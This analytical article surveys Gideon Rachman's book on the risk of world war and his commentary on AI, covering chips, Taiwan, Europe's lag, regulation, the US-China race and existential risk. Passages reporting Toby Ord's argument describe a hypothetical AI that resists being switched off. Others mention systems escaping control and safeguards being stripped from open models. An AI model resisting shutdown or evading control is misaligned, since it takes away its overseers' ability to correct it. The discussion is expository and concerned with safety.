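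The Lowy Institute's *Stop declaring World War III*, which appeared seven weeks before the book, accepts most of the same facts but draws the opposite conclusion, that today's conflicts overlap and affect each other without converging. North Korea's troops strengthen Rachman's case, but China's caution weakens it. China is the only one of the four that could turn these wars into a global one, and it has so far kept its army out of the fighting in both Ukraine and Iran.

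### Miscalculation and deterrence

Rachman gives no odds of a world war, but he thinks the danger is serious. He thinks the most likely cause is a fatal misjudgement of what the other side will tolerate, rather than a leader's decision to start a global war. Once a major power joined a regional war directly, the fighting could spread quickly.

Rachman returns here to the strongmen of his previous book. He thinks Putin, Xi and Trump all tend to believe that might makes right, and that this weakens the rule against changing borders by force. He includes Trump because of his claims on Greenland and his talk of making Canada the 51st state. So in Rachman's argument, the United States is both the main defender of the existing order and one of the countries undermining it.

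Rachman rejects the idea that the three leaders, if they think alike, might avoid war by agreeing on spheres of influence, with each power controlling its own neighbourhood. He objects that this ignores the neighbours. Ukraine has shown that a smaller country can refuse to be controlled and fight. He also doubts that the great powers would keep to the bargain. Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, so the United States would be unlikely to stand aside if China seized it. Europeans would not accept Poland or Romania falling back under Moscow's control.

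The idea became more topical a month after his essay, when Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen. The Rachman Review devoted an episode to whether the meeting was more than symbolic. Friendlier relations between the three would make a deliberate war less likely for a time. But they could also make it harder to believe American promises to Taiwan and Europe, which are central to Rachman's remedy.

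That remedy is credible military deterrence, which means that a state thinking of taking territory by force must expect a strong and united response. He argues that this, along with fear of nuclear war, helped keep the Cold War from becoming open war. He cites as warnings 1914, when Germany underestimated Britain's commitment to Belgian neutrality, and 1939, when Hitler expected Britain and France to back down again. Today Xi has to guess whether the United States would defend Taiwan, and Putin whether NATO would honour Article 5, its promise of collective defence. Rachman counts these uncertainties among the greatest dangers in the world.

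The 1939 case supports him well. Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence that March, but Hitler had watched the same leaders give way over Czechoslovakia and did not believe them. Historians disagree more about 1914. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark put much of the blame on the alliances, which turned a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a European war. On that reading, firm commitments can spread a conflict as well as prevent one. This matters most for Taiwan, where a clear American guarantee might deter an invasion or convince Beijing that it was running out of time.

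Rachman has also come to give much more weight to the fear of losing credibility, which he once thought exaggerated. In 2017 he regretted the pressure on great powers to prove their resolve, as over Syria, but credibility is now at the centre of his case for peace. The two positions are compatible, since a treaty with allies is a far more serious promise than a remark about a red line.

### Early reception

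The book has had little time to attract criticism. In *Danger Ahead*, published in the American online magazine Liberal Currents, Attia (2026) reviewed it alongside *Surviving Chaos* and said that the two books offered "valuable analysis and advice to liberal policy makers". *Dünya Üçüncü Dünya Savaşı’na mı sürükleniyor?* (2026), on the Turkish site Fayn, took up Rachman's warning about miscalculation and asked whether a new war was approaching or the familiar order was breaking down. The order could break down without a world war, and much of Rachman's evidence would fit that possibility equally well.

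Rachman's own newspaper, the Financial Times, named it a book of the year. Audible's page for the audiobook quotes praise from the historian Serhii Plokhy, the former White House adviser Fiona Hill and the writer Anne Applebaum, among others. Another endorsement comes from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, who called the book a "readable reminder that peace is not the natural condition of mankind". Allison had already argued in *Destined for War* (2017) that a rising China and an established United States were in danger of fighting. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these are poor evidence that the argument is sound.

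## Artificial intelligence in his columns, podcast and latest book

Rachman has focused mainly on which countries AI will make powerful. In the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made the technology famous, he was writing about who makes advanced computer chips and why Europe has so few large technology companies. His podcast covered the dangers of AI that July and has covered the subject several times since.

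### Chips and Europe's weakness

In "Why Taiwan matters to the world", a column from April 2023, Rachman gave three reasons for caring whether China takes the island: the future of political freedom, the balance of power in Asia and the world economy. On the economy, he warned that an invasion might destroy Taiwan's chip factories, and that if China captured them it would have a hold over every other economy. The first danger is more convincing, because the factories need machines, chemicals and software from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, so China would struggle to keep captured plants running. AI companies would suffer early in either case, because Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of their chips, relies heavily on Taiwan to make them.

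He made his clearest prediction about AI that June in "Europe has fallen behind America and the gap is growing", writing that American and Chinese companies would probably dominate its development. The world's seven largest technology companies were all American, and only two European ones made the top 20: ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and SAP, a German software company. Europe also tended to lose its most promising firms to American buyers. One of his examples was DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014.

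Some of his evidence for Europe's wider decline was weaker. He cited figures showing that the EU's economy was larger than America's in 2008 and much smaller by 2022. The figures exaggerate the change because they were in dollars, and the euro lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar between those years. But exchange rates cannot explain the shortage of technology companies, and the prediction about AI has held up. Europe's best-known AI developer, the French company Mistral, is far smaller than its main American rivals.

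Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is more hopeful about Europe's position. In the think tank's July 2026 interview *The AI Trilemma*, he agreed that total independence was a "pipe dream", but advised European leaders to build on the parts of the supply chain where they were already strong. He gave as examples ASML and Arm, a British company whose chip designs he said were in 99 per cent of smartphones.

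ASML is the better example, since nobody else makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government restricted their sale to China under American pressure, so having a vital company did not leave it free to act as it chose. Arm is based in Cambridge, but the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of it. Mallaby is right that Europe has more to bargain with than a list of the largest companies would suggest. But neither company is a leading AI developer, and Rachman's point was that Europe lacks one.

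### How much to fear AI

In *How much should we fear artificial intelligence?* on 6 July 2023, Rachman (2023) talked to Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, about the danger of AI and how the United States, Europe and China were responding. Five weeks earlier, hundreds of scientists and executives, including DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

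Bradford was about to publish *Digital Empires*, in which she distinguished three ways of governing technology. The United States leaves most decisions to companies, on the view that regulation hinders innovation. China uses technology to strengthen the state and the Communist Party's control. The EU starts from individual rights and writes laws to protect them.

Events that month fitted her scheme closely. A week after the episode, China published rules requiring providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". A week after that, seven American companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, which bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and places strict obligations on companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring. More than 150 European executives had just signed a letter complaining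 that the draft would make them less competitive.

If the executives were right, the EU was worsening the weakness that Rachman had described in his column. Bradford has since argued, in a 2024 law review article, that Europe does not have to choose between regulation and innovation. She blames its lag on a fragmented market, a shortage of risk capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty in attracting foreign talent. Rachman's column had also pointed to capital markets, along with universities and energy costs, so their explanations are fairly similar. European officials seem less sure than Bradford that regulation does not hold back innovation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for sensitive uses by more than a year.

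Bradford is best known for the "Brussels effect", her term for the EU's power to set standards far beyond its borders. Companies want to sell to the EU's hundreds of millions of consumers, and they often find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe. Mallaby doubts that this will work for AI. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), he called for urgent regulation but said Europe would have to follow the American lead. The Brussels effect depends on what a company sells in Europe, so European regulators have much less leverage over an American laboratory if the danger arises while it is training or testing an unreleased model.

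The companies have also become much richer since the 2023 episode. Bradford (2026) calculated that the six largest American technology firms made about $500 billion in profit in 2024 and were worth $20 trillion by January 2026. Nvidia alone was worth $4.5 trillion, and she noted that only three countries had a gross domestic product above $5 trillion. Such comparisons between companies and states are common, but they overstate the companies' size because market value reflects all the profits investors expect a company to make in future, while gross domestic product measures a single year's output. The profit figure is a better guide to what the companies can spend on AI or lobbying, and it is still larger than the annual output of most countries.

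### The race with China

By late 2025 Rachman was treating AI as a contest between the United States and China. In *The battle for AI supremacy*, Rachman (2025) asked John Thornhill, the Financial Times's innovation editor, and Caiwei Chen, who covers China for MIT Technology Review, which country would win. The podcast episode appeared on 13 November, ten months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors with a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones.

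The United States had the largest companies, the leading research and the best chips. Chinese developers were offering cheaper, more efficient models, many of them open for anyone to download and adapt. Rachman asked whether this approach could let China overtake the United States. It might, even if American models stayed slightly better, because a business in Brazil or Indonesia may prefer a model that is good enough and nearly free. Mallaby has made a similar point about China itself. In an opinion article that Newser's *Op-Ed* summarised, he put Chinese models only months behind American ones and thought China might already be ahead in industrial uses such as mining and railway maintenance.

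The answer therefore depends on what counts as winning. In Washington, many people mean reaching artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes the resulting strategy. On the assumption that the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage, the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the chips to keep up. Graylin accepts that the competition is real, but he thinks this account of it is incomplete and that acting on it could produce results far worse than the threat it is meant to counter.

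Graylin's objection applies to Rachman's episode, which was framed around who would win a "high-stakes competition". That framing comes easily to Rachman, who has described relations between the major powers as zero-sum since 2010. Part of the AI contest is zero-sum, since only one country can have the most capable models. But safety is not, because an AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm both countries, whichever one built it.

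Rachman discusses the race between the United States and China without simply adopting it as his own view of the world. He asked whether China would overtake the United States, which is different from arguing that Americans must stop it at any cost. His 2023 column on Joe Biden presented chip controls as evidence that Biden had continued Donald Trump's approach to China. That observation about American policy leaves open whether the controls are wise.

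### The backlash

On 28 May 2026 Rachman interviewed Mallaby on The Rachman Review about why public hostility to AI was growing and what governments could do. Mallaby had just written *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis and a history of DeepMind, the company Rachman had used three years earlier to show how Europe loses its best firms. The episode's recommended articles covered the threat to consulting firms, an appeal by the Pope and how quickly people had stripped the safeguards from Meta's and Google's models.

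In The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?*, Mallaby expected AI to bring large benefits for science and medicine, but also cyberattacks and possibly new biological weapons. He had at first dismissed the idea of AI turning against people as science fiction, but came to take it seriously while reporting the book. He spent that time with people who both build the technology and fear it, and discussed this contradiction with the political scientist Yascha Mounk that spring. Close access to Hassabis and his circle gave him good information, but may also have led him to share their assumptions about how powerful AI will become.

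Rachman thinks the United States cannot stop China from building powerful AI, so his boldest proposal is that Washington give up its chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy with Beijing on safety. His model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The two governments would work together to keep the most advanced AI away from rogue states and terrorists. He believes Beijing might be interested because Chinese executives and scholars told him they were also worried about safety.

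This plan has serious difficulties. Inspectors can enforce the nuclear treaty because uranium and plutonium are scarce and hard to process, whereas anyone can copy an open model in minutes. China would have to restrict the open models that have been its main strength in the race. The United States could stop selling chips again, but it could not take back those it had already sold. A workable agreement would probably have to lift the controls in stages, as each side proved that it was keeping its promises.

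In 2010, Rachman forecast that rivalry would stop the major powers from dealing with shared dangers. The reasoning behind that forecast would make him doubtful about Mallaby's bargain, but it does not rule the bargain out, as the 2014 understanding on emissions showed.

Martin Wolf, the Financial Times' chief economics commentator, took up the same problem in his column a few weeks later. *We have to manage the AI revolution*, his third column in a row on AI, called for a global agreement on how to control the technology. Wolf thinks AI poses some existential dangers and also threatens democracy, the rule of law and personal accountability. He admits that it will be hard to regulate, partly because companies and governments are competing fiercely. The Irish Times reprinted Wolf's columns on regulating AI that June. They could be mistaken for Rachman's, since both men write opinion columns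 for the Financial Times.

### Could AI end humanity?

Around the beginning of October 2026, Rachman asked Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, whether governments could still regulate AI effectively or had left it too late. According to The Rachman Review, safety incidents and warnings from within the industry had set off a new wave of fear. In 2023 his podcast had introduced the danger of AI as something scientists were warning about. By the time he spoke to Ord, there had been incidents, and Anthropic, a leading AI company, had warned investors of "existential risks to humanity" as it prepared to sell shares.

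Ord had argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that people control the planet because of their intelligence and ability to cooperate, rather than their strength. In his view, if they built systems better than themselves at nearly everything, they would keep control only if those systems shared their goals or reliably obeyed them, and nobody knew how to ensure either. A system with different goals would also have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not achieve those goals once it was off.

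He put the chance that such a system would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about one in ten. By existential catastrophe he meant either extinction or a collapse from which humanity's prospects never recovered. He put the total for all the risks he considered at one in six. These figures are his own judgements, and no record of past disasters could confirm them. But the case for precautions does not depend on exact figures, since even a risk of one in a hundred would be far higher than most people accept from any other technology.

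Other writers on international politics were less willing to put the risk of extinction first. Two or three weeks before the episode, Ian Bremmer (2026), who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The AI risks being ignored* that the risks in the headlines might not be the ones worth worrying about. The same day, Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took Anthropic's warning seriously but cautioned against using it to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with China.

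Krasodomski's caution is justified. A large company may sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still gain from rules that only large companies can afford to follow. A government can also use the danger as a reason to develop the technology before its rivals do, which would leave everyone less time for safety work. The danger could still be real in both cases, so Ord's argument and Krasodomski's can both be right.

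The title of Rachman's episode, "Could AI really end humanity?", sounds sceptical, but inviting Ord suggests that he at least thinks the possibility deserves serious discussion. He has not publicly estimated how likely it is.

### AI and the risk of war

The podcast's notes on *War Is Interested In You* mention wars in Europe and the Middle East and China's ambitions towards Taiwan, but not AI. The book's argument is most closely related to AI where it deals with Taiwan's chips, which Rachman gives as a reason the United States would be unlikely to let China have the island. AI has strengthened this reason since his 2023 column, because the most advanced chips now matter to American military planning as well as to the world economy. In November 2026, Rachman and Evan Medeiros discussed trade, technology and Taiwan as sources of tension between the United States and China.

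The notes on his four AI episodes do not cover military uses of AI, although these bear directly on his view that a world war would most likely begin with a misjudgement. Software that identifies targets and recommends strikes may give commanders better information, but it can also leave them less time to notice a mistake.

The race could create another danger. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a permanent military advantage through AI, they might decide that waiting was riskier than acting. Credible deterrence, which Rachman proposes as a remedy, would be much less reliable against a government that expected to lose everything by holding back.
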